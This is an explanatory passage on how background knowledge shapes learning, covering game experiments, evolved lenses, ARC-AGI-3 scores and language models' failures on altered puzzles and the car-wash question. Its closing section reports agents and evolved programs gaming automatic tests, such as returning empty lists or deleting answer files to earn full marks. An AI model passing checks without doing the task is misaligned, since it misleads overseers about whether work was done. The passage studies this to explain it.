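The team built a small browser platform game. The player moves a character with the arrow keys, climbs ladders, picks up a key and takes it to a door. Touching a pink monster, jumping on spikes or falling below the lowest platform restarts the game. The researchers recruited 120 people online for each version and asked them to finish as quickly as possible, but didn't tell them the goal. Nobody played more than one version.

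The route to the door was the same in every version. Most versions changed only how things looked, while the others changed how the ladders, gravity or arrow keys worked. The table gives averages per player. Its last column counts the different game states a player visited, which measures how much they had to explore.

| Version | Minutes | Deaths | States visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
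| Objects and ladders drawn as plain coloured blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes and fire for ladders | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
| Plain blocks hidden among many dummy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| Empty space filled with textures like those of platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| The same, with no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
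| Ladders that need alternating left and right presses | 3.6 | 6 | 5,942 |
| Screen turned on its side, so that things fall sideways | about 3 | more than original | more than original |
| Arrow keys reversed | about 3 | more than original | more than original |
| All visual clues hidden | 20 | 40 | nine times the original |

In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door. When the key and door were both drawn as plain blocks, only 42 of 120 people reached the key first. Players had learned from the picture of a key how the game gave its reward, which the instructions never mentioned. Misleading pictures slowed people down even more than plain blocks did, because their knowledge now led them towards the spikes.

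With all the visual clues hidden, people wandered almost at random. So many gave up that the researchers raised the payment from $1 to $2.25, and many players said they could finish only by memorising the level. If the 20-minute average leaves out the people who quit, it understates the difficulty. The researchers also made a version with reversed gravity and scrambled keys, which they could barely finish themselves, even after playing hundreds of games on an earlier version.

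### Which knowledge mattered most

Dubey and colleagues conclude that the most important knowledge is very general. In their ranking, the most important is the expectation that anything that stands out from its surroundings is worth investigating. The second is the expectation that things that look alike behave alike, so a player who has died on one spike avoids the rest. Knowing what particular objects mean, and which surfaces can be walked on or climbed, matters less, and knowing how to work a ladder matters least.

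Children acquire this knowledge in roughly the same order. Infants perceive separate objects by about two months and group similar things at three to five months. They can't quickly recognise particular objects, or tell a walkable step from a cliff, until around 18 months or later.

The ranking is less secure than it looks in the table, because two of the versions hid more than one thing. The dummy blocks were added to the game with plain blocks, which already hid the meanings of the objects. Hiding the meanings added 2.5 minutes to the original time, and the dummy blocks added another 3.4. But the dummy blocks had the smaller effect in proportion, multiplying the time by 1.8 after hiding the meanings had multiplied it by 2.4. The version in which no two platforms looked alike also hid more than one thing. Separating these effects would be difficult, because players who can recognize a key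 can also tell that it is an object.

The experiment shows that general expectations help players about as much as specific facts such as "keys open doors". A designer listing everything a player needs to know would probably remember the specific facts, but might never think to mention a general expectation, such as that objects are more interesting than empty space.

### A learner with nothing to lose

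The full game was too hard for the reinforcement learning methods of the time, so Dubey and colleagues tested an agent on a smaller one, in which a robot has to reach a princess. People finished this game in just under a minute, with about 3,000 key inputs. When new textures hid what the objects were, people needed roughly twice as much time and twice as many inputs. The agent, which had an added incentive to explore, needed about 4 million inputs with either the original or the new textures. At the human rate of 3,000 a minute, that is about 22 hours of play. A3C, the method that did badly on the altered Breakout games, hadn't come close to solving the game after 10 million steps.

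The agent also took about as long as before when the researchers hid the objects among dummies or disguised the platforms. This suggests that the altered games weren't simply harder to see. People slowed down because they could no longer use what they already knew, and the agent had never had that knowledge.

The exception was the version in which similar things no longer looked similar, where the agent needed nearly twice as many steps. The researchers attribute this to the agent's convolutional network, which detects the same visual patterns anywhere on the screen. An engineer who chooses such a network gives the agent a little background knowledge. The averages come from five successful runs per version, so they don't show how often the agent failed.

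Knowledge can also stop people from exploring. In another small game, the researchers hid extra rewards in what looked like empty space. All 30 players assumed that the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as the players did. The players' assumption was still sensible, and would have helped them in nearly any game made for people to enjoy.

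### Two hours against 924

The 1983 Atari game Frostbite suggests how large the difference could be in a commercial game. The player builds an igloo by jumping between ice floes that drift left and right. Landing on a white floe adds a piece to the igloo and turns the floe blue. Once the igloo is complete, the player must get inside before time runs out, while avoiding bears, geese and the water.

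*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) compared a professional games tester with DQN, a network that learned 49 Atari games from the screen and the score. The professional practised one of the games, Frostbite, for about two hours. DQN trained on 200 million frames, or 924 hours of play, and scored less than 10% as much as the professional. An improved version was barely better than random play after two hours, reached 19% of the professional's score after 116 hours, and eventually reached 83%.

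Two of the researchers also tried the game. After watching two minutes of expert play on YouTube, they scored 7,810 and 6,710 within 20 minutes of practice, compared with the professional's average of 4,335. These scores are only illustrative, since they come from single games by two people who had thought a great deal about Frostbite. DQN's task was easier in one respect, because the game awards points for every white floe, which led the network towards the igloo one step at a time. Even without those points, a person can see a half-built igloo and guess what to do with it.

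Lake and colleagues also list new goals that a player could adopt at once, such as getting the lowest possible score, or beating a friend by just a little to avoid embarrassing them. They didn't test this conjecture about people, but it is hard to doubt. DQN would need retraining for each goal, because it had learned which actions raise the score and not how the game works. Beating a friend by just a little also requires knowledge about friends that isn't in Frostbite.

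### The reply that evolution and childhood are training too

A reviewer of the Frostbite comparison objected that DQN and the professional weren't doing the same task. DQN started from nothing, while the professional had played other games and had a lifetime of experience with objects, falling and cold water. Some researchers add that hundreds of millions of years of evolution were, in effect, earlier training for the human brain.

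The numbers support the objection. A 20-year-old who has slept eight hours a night has been awake for about 117,000 hours, and 924 hours is less than 1% of that. The Frostbite figures therefore don't show that people learn faster from the same experience.

Lake and colleagues accept all this and say it is their point. People learn a new game quickly because they always bring prior knowledge to it, so a machine meant to learn like a person needs a comparable starting point. They take no position on how much of that knowledge is innate. This seems right, and it also applies to anyone designing a reward, because a robot arm that doesn't know which way up a brick goes will flip it, whether or not it is fair to compare the arm with a person.

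Lake and colleagues were less sure how a machine could get this knowledge. Some other researchers hoped that enough data, tasks and computing power would provide it. Lake and colleagues thought this was worth trying but might not be realistic. They argued that evolution could change the structure of the brain, whereas training only adjusts the strength of connections in a network whose structure people have already chosen. They thought engineers might have to build in some basic understanding of objects, forces and other people's goals. In the following decade, large language models became a test of that doubt.

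### A lens 20 metres thick

Specialists have background knowledge that other people lack, and they leave it out of their success criteria too. At a 1990 conference, lens designers held a friendly contest for the sharpest lens of a certain type. According to *MQUARTET.LEN*, a page about the winning design, the lens had to have four pieces of a standard glass called BK7, a focal length of 100 millimetres, an aperture of f/3 and a field of view of 15 degrees. Of the 44 entries, the best five were essentially the same, and people speculated that no better design existed.

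Gagné, Beaulieu and colleagues (2007) then ran an evolutionary algorithm on the problem in *Human-Competitive Lens System Design with Evolution Strategies*. The algorithm's best design focused light into a spot 0.00167 millimetres across by their measure, 23% smaller than the winner's 0.00218. But the design was 23 metres long, 230 times its focal length, and one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick.

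The design broke no rules, because the contest didn't limit the lens's length or require it to be practical. Gagné and colleagues could therefore fairly say that they had disproved the belief about the best possible design. The design was a failure only for anyone who wanted to make the lens. The human designers had evidently all kept to a sensible size without being asked.

The team also tried a real commission that did have size limits, including a maximum of 44 millimetres from the front of the lens to the detector. Experts at Canada's National Optics Institute had spent about 40 hours on it. The evolved design met the size limit and made a spot about half as large as the one made by the experts' design. Thibault, Gagné and colleagues then simulated manufacturing both designs with ordinary small errors in thickness and alignment (*Evolutionary Algorithms Applied to Lens Design*, 2005).

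Over 20 simulated copies of each design, these errors enlarged the experts' spot by 300% on average and the evolved one by 850%. An estimated 90% of lenses made to the experts' design would have a spot smaller than 32 micrometres, compared with 63 micrometres for the evolved design. The experts' lens was therefore better when manufactured, although it was worse in theory.

Limiting the length had ruled out one absurd result, but the score still didn't account for manufacturing errors. Thibault, an optical designer, writes that a good lens shape is "somewhat difficult to put into numbers" and has more to do with a designer's feeling for it. He suggests adding sensitivity to manufacturing errors as a second objective. This should work, since software can already calculate that sensitivity, but designers who reject odd shapes by eye don't need to calculate it for those shapes.

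### Underground layouts that beat the true one

Geologists searching for oil set off an explosion near the surface and record the echoes. Waves travel at different speeds through different kinds of rock, so the echoes contain information about what lies below. Working out the layout of the rock from the recordings is difficult because many possible layouts have to be compared. *Using Domain Knowledge in Evolutionary System Identification* (Schoenauer and Sebag, 2002) describes Marc Schoenauer's work with a doctoral student, F. Mansanne, and the French Petroleum Institute on an evolutionary algorithm for this task.

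There were two ways to score a layout. One was to simulate the explosion and compare the simulated echoes with the recording, which took a lot of computing. The other, which geologists already used, was to process the recording as if the layout were correct and check whether the reflections lined up horizontally. The second method was about ten times faster, and the geologists considered it more reliable.

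The team tested the faster score on echoes from an artificial underground whose true layout they knew. The algorithm found layouts that scored higher than the true one but were geologically ridiculous, with slow layers sandwiched between very fast ones. According to Schoenauer and Sebag, even a first-year geophysics student would have rejected them.

The geologists knew the missing rules, which were that wave speed doesn't jump sharply between neighbouring regions and that deep rock isn't slow. But they had always applied the score to layouts that a geologist had proposed, which already obeyed those rules. Among sensible layouts, lined-up reflections are good evidence of the right one. The procedure had relied on both the score and the geologist's judgement about what to score, and nobody had written that judgement down when the algorithm took over the choosing. The same explanation fits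 the lenses, and it is more specific than saying that the experts forgot.

The team also found no easy way to add a rule about neighbouring layers afterwards, because the algorithm described a layout as a changing list of points, each with its own wave speed. Instead, they alternated the two scores, using the fast one for five to ten generations and the full simulation for the next two to five. Absurd layouts that did well on the fast score did badly on the full simulation. The best results had an average error of about 12%, and less than 5% over three quarters of the area. This repair required no list of common-sense rules, but it was possible only because the team had a second, independent test.

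### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, tests whether an AI system can work out an unfamiliar game on its own. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report, describes the aim as "easy for humans, hard for AI". Earlier ARC tests used static puzzles, while the new one requires a player to explore, remember and plan.

According to *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026), the player receives one or more 64-by-64 grids of coloured squares each turn, along with a list of available actions and the number of levels completed. The actions may include moving in four directions, clicking on a square, or undoing a move. Nobody tells the player what the shapes are, what the actions do, or how to finish a level.

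According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the games assume only "core knowledge", psychologists' term for infants' early understanding of objects, number, space and other agents. The games therefore resemble the version of Dubey and colleagues' game with plain coloured blocks. A player can't recognise a key, but can still expect a coloured shape to matter and two identical shapes to behave alike.

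The foundation tested about 500 members of the public, whom it had not chosen for skill at puzzles. For each level, the benchmark is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. *VISTA* (2026) sets out the scoring:

- A player who completes a level in the benchmark number of actions gets 100% for it. Using fewer actions can raise this to 115%, and using more lowers it.
- An unfinished level scores zero.
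- Later levels count for more, and a game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed.

For example, if a game had three levels weighted 1, 2 and 3, a player who finished only the first two could score at most 50%, however quickly they played. Counting actions penalises a program that tries everything, as Dubey and colleagues' agent did over 4 million inputs.

People can solve every game in the test, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's records that the average tester scored 48%. A person who gets stuck halfway loses the levels that count the most.

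### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

At the launch in March, the foundation reported that every leading model scored below 1%. In July, OpenAI reported scores of 0.4% for GPT-5.5 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and argued that the test setup partly caused the low scores. The setup discarded the model's private reasoning after each action, so the model had to work out the game again on every turn. It also deleted the oldest part of the record when it grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

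ARC Prize now reports results for two setups. The standard setup is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup uses each company's own system for keeping its model's reasoning. The November scores below come from Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (both 2026), the first of which quotes ARC Prize.

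| Model | Month reported in 2026 | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading models at launch | March | under 1% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 79% | – |

In the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human benchmark on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation found that once a leading model has understood how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected people to stay more efficient even after models could finish the games. The model wrote itself compact notes on where the objects were, what each control did and which moves to make next. Those notes are close to what Lake and colleagues thought DQN lacked, a description of how the game works that a player can use to plan.

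The difference between the two setups seems to be mostly memory. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% in the adapted setup even with its reasoning effort set to "none", but only 35.2% in the standard one, though it presumably had the same background knowledge both times. People playing these games also remember what they were thinking a minute ago, so the adapted setup is arguably fairer for comparing AI systems with people. The standard setup is arguably fairer for comparing different companies' systems.

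### What the scores imply about background knowledge

These results make the Frostbite comparison out of date, because a program no longer needs hundreds of hours to understand a new game that a person understands in minutes. They are also some evidence against Lake and colleagues' doubt that large amounts of training could supply the starting point people have. This evidence is not decisive, because the researchers thought the networks might also need a different structure, and companies have changed both the structure and the training of their models since 2016.

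It is less clear where the models got this ability. They may have learned general expectations about objects and goals from text and pictures that people made. They may also have practised on many similar games, since the foundation has published 25 examples and anyone can write more. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026), a longstanding critic of claims about neural networks, calls the result impressive but says the key question is how robust the ability is. He also complains that outsiders know little about how the system works. Dubey and colleagues' method would be a good way to find out more. If researchers hid the objects in an ARC-AGI-3 game among dummies, a model that relied on the same expectations as people should slow down as people did.

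Specialised systems have also improved. According to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a team called Tufa Labs won the year's ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, using a system that runs without an internet connection. A high score therefore does not strictly require as much background knowledge as the largest commercial models have.

A perfect score is also weak evidence of the knowledge that was missing from the lens and geology problems, because ARC-AGI-3 deliberately leaves out everything people learn after infancy, such as how factories work or how rock behaves deep underground. ARC Prize points out that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world, and doesn't claim that GPT-6 Astra has general human-level intelligence.

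ARC-AGI-3 also shows players when they have guessed the wrong goal. A level ends when the player reaches the hidden goal, so after a wrong guess the level continues. The lens algorithm got no such correction because its 23-metre design passed every check that anyone had written. A current language model has almost certainly read enough about cameras to know that such a lens is useless, but ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test whether the model would use that knowledge when the score rewards only a smaller spot.

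## Language models that answered the familiar puzzle instead of the one asked

An ARC-AGI-3 game is new to a language model, so the model has no old answer to repeat. But it has probably read a famous riddle and its solution many times, and may repeat that solution when one word of the riddle is changed. In the best-known trick question of 2026, which was about a car wash, 42 of 53 models advised the owner of a dirty car to walk there.

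### Predicting the next word

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, or piece of a word, based on the text so far. Its first and longest phase of training uses a vast amount of text and the same error formula as the image classifiers, with the actual next word in place of the right label. The model can lower its error by learning anything that helps it predict that word, including which sentences are more common than others.

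McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, argue that this affects a model even on tasks with exactly one right answer. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an output is

$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{input}) \propto P(\text{input} \mid \text{output}) \times P(\text{output})$$

On the right, the first factor measures how well the output fits the question, and the second measures how common the output is in general. Suppose a coded message could stand for either of two sentences, and the correct one is 1,000 times rarer in ordinary text. If a model has learned the code well, the letters might fit the correct sentence a million times better than the common one, which makes the correct sentence 1,000 times more probable overall. If the model has learned the code poorly and the letters fit the correct sentence only 100 times better, the common sentence is 10 times more probable.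 McCoy and colleagues don't claim that a model calculates the two factors separately, only that its errors should follow this pattern.

Companies then train the model to follow instructions and, in newer systems, to reason. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and reinforcement learning typically rewards it for a correct final answer. This encourages careful work even when the right answer is unusual text. But the training starts from a network already shaped by next-word prediction.

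### A cipher that worked at 13 and failed at 12

A shift cipher moves every letter the same number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "How" becomes "Ipx". The decoding procedure is the same for all 25 possible shifts, but three of them are much more common in print. Online forums hide spoilers with a shift of 13, Julius Caesar used 3, and explanations of the cipher often start with 1.

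McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to decode 100 ordinary sentences at each shift, telling it the shift and showing it an example. GPT-4 decoded 82% of the sentences at a shift of 1, 76% at 3 and about half at 13. It scored below 3% at every other shift, including 2% at a shift of 2.

Its wrong answers were often fluent. With a shift of 12, "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" came out as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The first four words of the answer have the right number of letters, but the rest has little to do with the message.

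Other tasks showed the same pattern.

| Task | Common version | GPT-4 | Rare version | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make an acronym | From first letters | 76% | From second letters | 3% |
| Sort words | Alphabetical order | 80% | Reverse order | 32% |
| Calculate | Multiply by 9/5, add 32 | 33% | Multiply by 7/5, add 31 | 0% |

The common calculation converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. Sorting helps check whether reverse order is simply harder. Numbers in ascending and descending order are about equally common in text, and GPT-4 sorted them about equally well, at 82% and 80%.

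GPT-4 also did better when the answer was more common. At a shift of 13, it decoded 51% of ordinary sentences but 13% of scrambled ones. Most of these tests asked for an answer without any working, and letting the model show its working would have raised the scores. The tests therefore show which version was harder for the model, but they don't prove that it could never do the harder one.

In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on an early version of o1, OpenAI's new reasoning model. It did almost as well on rare tasks as on common ones. On acronyms, o1 scored 100% with first letters and 99.9% with second letters. But its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 92% for the most probable sentences to 47% for the least probable, and a shift of 12 was still harder than a shift of 13 unless the sentence was easy.

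The researchers suggested letting models run programs. A short program decodes every shift equally well, so the cipher now matters mainly as a clear demonstration of the mechanism.

### A boat with room for everyone

In an old riddle, a farmer has to take a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a boat that holds only one of them at a time. The wolf will eat the goat, or the goat the cabbage, if the farmer leaves them alone together. The solution takes seven crossings:

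1. Take the goat across.
2. Return alone.
3. Take the wolf across.
4. Bring the goat back.
5. Take the cabbage across.
6. Return alone.
7. Take the goat across.

*ICL Optimized Fragility* (2025) uses an altered version of the river-crossing puzzle, adapted from work by Sean Williams and James Huckle, in which the boat has three separate and secure compartments. The farmer can now load everything and cross once. A model that recites the usual seven crossings goes wrong on the first, when it needlessly leaves the wolf and the cabbage behind. The fourth crossing is the clearest sign of the old puzzle, because it brings the goat back even though the boat has room for all three. The recited plan still gets everything across uneaten, so a test that checked only for that would pass it.

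Some altered versions are still real puzzles. In one from *GIM* (2026), a 60-kilogram traveller must cross a river with a 10-kilogram wolf, a 10-kilogram goat, a 1-kilogram cabbage and a 1-kilogram dove that provides 5 kilograms of lift when held. The raft carries up to 70 kilograms. The traveller can finish in three crossings by taking the goat over, returning, and bringing the other three together, since that last load weighs 60 + 10 + 1 + 1 − 5 = 67 kilograms. Four leading models from the spring of 2026 averaged about 80% of the marks, so by then this kind of change caused only occasional trouble.

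*Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes a reasoning model that solved the original version of a puzzle instead of the altered one it was given. The original asks how fast a pair of rabbits multiplies, and the answer is the Fibonacci sequence, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on. In the altered version, the pair is permanently infertile. A model without special training for reasoning correctly answered that the population stays the same. The reasoning model dismissed that reading as trivial, took "infertile" to mean temporarily infertile, and went back to the Fibonacci sequence.

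### Easier puzzles, lower scores

Single answers like these don't show how often the problem occurs. Malek, Ge and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Princeton made small edits to 97 well-known puzzles so that the answers became obvious (*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, 2025).

One of the puzzles has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour, and the question is whether they can all end up the same colour. They can't, because each meeting changes the difference between any two colours by 0 or 3. Two colours can both reach zero only if their numbers differ by a multiple of 3, and here the differences are 2, 2 and 4. The edited version has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so the purple and yellow ones can pair off and all turn maroon.

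The model o1 answered the edited version correctly, but it never mentioned pairing off. It went through the original puzzle's argument about remainders, found that the argument no longer ruled out an all-maroon island, and concluded that one was possible. That doesn't follow, because an all-maroon island could still be impossible for another reason.

The team also had language models reword 64 of the edited puzzles, keeping the logic but changing the setting, and then checked the results. For example, the chameleons became football fans who switch teams. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on these 64.

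| Model | Original puzzle | Edited to be easy | Easy version reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 52 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67 | 55 | 63 |
| o1 | 77 | 50 | 59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72 | 55 | 66 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80 | 67 | 73 |
| o3 | 73 | 75 | 80 |

Every model did better once the puzzle no longer sounded like the famous one. This is good evidence that the models could follow the easy logic and that the old wording hindered them. OpenAI's o3, from 2025, no longer did worse on the edited puzzles than on the originals in this set.

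Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Recitation over Reasoning*, found a larger effect with 158 Chinese problems, mostly at primary-school level. In one, two cars 300 kilometres apart drive towards each other at 60 and 70 kilometres an hour, so the gap closes at 130 kilometres an hour and they meet after about 2.3 hours. In the altered version they drive away from each other, so the gap grows and they never meet. Across all the problems, such changes lowered the average score by 52 points, and o1's score fell from 86% to 30%.

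The models may have assumed a misprint, as a teacher might after reading that two cars drive apart, followed by a question about when they meet. This explains some of the errors but probably not most of them. When Yan and colleagues told the models that the problems contained no mistakes and asked them to read each one literally, o1's score on the altered problems rose only to 41%, and the average drop was still 47 points. A person who suspected a misprint would also usually mention it.

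### Undersized kiwis

In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 school math problems from GSM8K, a popular test, into templates. They made 50 versions of each problem, changing the names and numbers but keeping the reasoning the same. Scores fell on the new versions, and the researchers concluded that language models imitate the steps of solutions they have seen instead of reasoning.

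Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the 25 models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. The new versions also contained larger numbers, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had said that the range did not increase significantly. When Długosz and colleagues accounted for the larger numbers, the effect was no longer significant in four of the eight. Mistakes in multiplying large numbers are a problem with arithmetic and are weak evidence that a model can't reason.

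The criticism doesn't apply to the more striking experiment in *GSM-Symbolic*, which added an irrelevant remark to each problem. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis, but the models o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. One small model's accuracy on such problems fell by more than 65%.

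Mirzadeh and colleagues suspect that the models' training problems contained only the information needed to solve them. Schoolchildren learn to expect this too, but they also know that small kiwis still count as kiwis. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence of how current models would perform.

### Walk or drive?

On 15 February 2026, a Mastodon user called Kévin posted four chat assistants' answers to a new question: should someone who wants to wash their car walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away? *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that all four recommended walking, even though the car has to be at the car wash.

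Within days, Wunderlich followed the screenshots with a systematic test, *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*. He asked each model the question ten times, requiring it to choose "walk" or "drive" and leaving space for reasons. Only five models answered "drive" every time: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite and Grok-4. GPT-5 did so seven times out of ten, and 33 models never did, including GPT-5.2 and every other Claude model tested.

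The usual reason for recommending walking was that 50 metres is a short distance and walking saves fuel. Claude Opus 4.5 suggested walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it. Perplexity's Sonar first recommended driving because walking burns calories and producing food uses energy. In all ten later runs, it gave the same argument but recommended walking.

Wunderlich's company, Opper, sells tools for working with language models, so it has an interest in showing that they are unreliable. But it also considered the objection that people would fail too. A survey company put the same forced choice to 10,000 people, and 71.5% said "drive". That beats most of the models, but 28.5% still chose to walk. Careless clicking can't easily explain all of these wrong answers, because half of all random clicks would be right, so 57% of the respondents would have had to click at random.

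### Why the distance won

Li and colleagues looked for the cause in seven models whose probabilities outsiders can read directly. They measured each model's preference for walking as

$$s = \ln\frac{P(\text{walk})}{P(\text{drive})}$$

and varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. They did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near.

If a model treated the car as a requirement, its preference should stay below zero at every distance to the car wash. Instead, the car-wash curve had nearly the same shape as the coffee curve, only lower:

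$$s_{\text{wash}}(d) \approx s_{\text{coffee}}(d) + \delta$$

The shift $\delta$ ranged from −2.0 to −10.1, depending on the model. Needing the car therefore counted in favour of driving, but at short distances the habit of walking outweighed it. Six of the seven models recommended walking when the car wash was 100 metres away, and switched to driving at between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The imaginary classifier shown a cow on sand failed in a similar way, because it gave the cow's shape less weight than the sand.

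The seventh model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, got the answer right, but it didn't treat the car as a requirement either. It barely preferred walking even for coffee 10 metres away, with $s = 0.9$, or odds of about 2.5 to 1. A shift of −2.5 brings $s$ to −1.6, or odds of about 5 to 1 for driving.

### The gift-card test

A model that always answers "drive" would get a perfect score on the car-wash question. To detect this, Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of questions that differ by a few words at most. Changing "couch" to "lamp", for example, makes the object light enough for a person to carry, which changes the best action. The table shows how often each model gave the action that the hidden requirement calls for, such as driving, when the requirement applied and when it didn't.

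| | Requirement applies | Requirement removed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 88 points |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 87 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% | 83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 41 |

Claude Opus 4.6 has a perfect score in the first column, but the second column shows that it sometimes chooses driving when walking would do. The human figures somewhat overstate how well people do, because Li and colleagues kept only questions on which the raters largely agreed.

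Most of the remaining mistakes in the first column were on questions like the car-wash one, where some object has to be at the destination. On average, the ten models chose correctly 73% of the time on those questions and at least 92% of the time on the others. The average was 46% when the task was to have new tyres put on a car at a shop across the street.

### Missing knowledge or unused knowledge

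These failures may mean that language models lack common sense and only imitate people who have it. Or the models may have the relevant knowledge but not always apply it, which would explain why a hint can be enough to get the right answer.

Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, gives an example of such a hint. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed the car-wash question in all 20 trials. When Jo made it set out the situation, the task, the action and the result before answering, it passed 85% of the time. Details about the car and where it was parked raised the pass rate to only 30%. Stating the task seems to work because "get the car washed" mentions the car, while "50 metres" does not.

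The fix is fragile. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed all 100 trials with the same instructions, and that each answer mentioned that the car had to be there. When the instructions were placed inside two longer prompts of the kind a commercial product uses, the pass rate fell to 0% with one and 30% with the other.

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea of unused knowledge more directly. It gave 12 models 1,145 requests for impossible things, such as lighting a cigarette lighter 50 metres under water, and included numbers that made each request look like a calculation problem. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, but it identified the problem and declined in only 54.8% of cases. GPT-5.5 did so in 45.5%. These rates are a poor guide to everyday use, because the team kept rewriting the requests until a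 strong model failed.

Sometimes a model pointed out the problem and then produced the useless plan anyway. The team took such cases from four models and asked about the relevant fact on its own. More than 90% of the answers were correct. This shows that the knowledge was available in those cases, which is unsurprising because the models had already mentioned the problem. The experiment didn't test cases in which the model never mentioned it.

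Li and colleagues' paired questions reveal another weakness in the evidence from hints. Every request in Wu and colleagues' test is impossible, so an instruction that made a model object to everything would appear to solve the problem. On the paired questions, telling models to think step by step made almost no difference, and asking GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions first made it slightly worse at telling the two versions apart. When the researchers told DeepSeek R1 to imagine that the most obvious resource was missing, it applied nonexistent requirements 31 percentage points more often.

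Even so, the second reading fits the evidence better. The need for the car lowered the preference for walking in all seven models that Li and colleagues measured, which could hardly happen if the models knew nothing about car washes. The 28.5% of people who answered wrongly surely knew that a car has to be present to be washed. They presumably read quickly and answered a more familiar question about short trips.

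But knowledge that a model uses only when given a hint is of limited use to someone asking for advice. The best hints come from people who already know what the model will overlook, and a user who knew that wouldn't need to ask. The critics have a point in this practical sense, since part of what people mean by common sense is noticing which facts matter without being prompted.

GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 came out after these tests. Their results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that they may do better, though those games contain no famous wording to mislead them. The car-wash question is also less informative for newer models, because it has circulated widely online since February. A newer model may have been trained on the right answer many times and could repeat "drive" from memory. Asking whether to walk or drive to the car wash to buy a gift card would reveal more, because that errand doesn't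 require the car.

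## Language-model agents that passed the test without doing the task

The models that recommended walking to the car wash could do no more than give bad advice. A *language-model agent* can also act, using tools to run code and edit files over many steps. An automatic test often determines whether the agent has succeeded, and the agent can sometimes pass it without doing the task. Much simpler programs were already doing this in the 1990s.

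### A sorting program that returned nothing

GenProg is an evolutionary algorithm that repairs faulty software. A person writes a set of tests, and the algorithm favours the altered versions of the program that pass the most. As Lehman and colleagues recount, researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried it on a program that sometimes failed to sort a list of numbers. GenProg changed the program so that it always returned an empty list, which passed the tests.

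The tests checked only whether the output was in order. For an output $b_1, b_2, \dots, b_m$, that means

$$b_i \le b_{i+1} \quad \text{for every } i \text{ from } 1 \text{ to } m-1$$

An empty list passes a test that only checks whether neighbouring numbers are in order, because it has no neighbouring numbers. The list 1, 2, 3 would also pass, whatever the input was. A complete test would also check that the output contains the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. A human programmer doesn't need to be told to keep the same numbers, because people sort a list in order to use what is in it.

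In other experiments with GenProg, the fitness function compared each program's output with the right answers, stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores, although they were still broken. One program had accidentally deleted the files, and the comparison gave full marks when the answers were missing. The deletion raised its rivals' scores just as much, so selection did not particularly favour the program that made it.

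When another project limited processor use, it got programs that slept forever, because sleeping uses no processor time. The researchers eventually got working programs in all these cases by changing the fitness function or forbidding certain actions.

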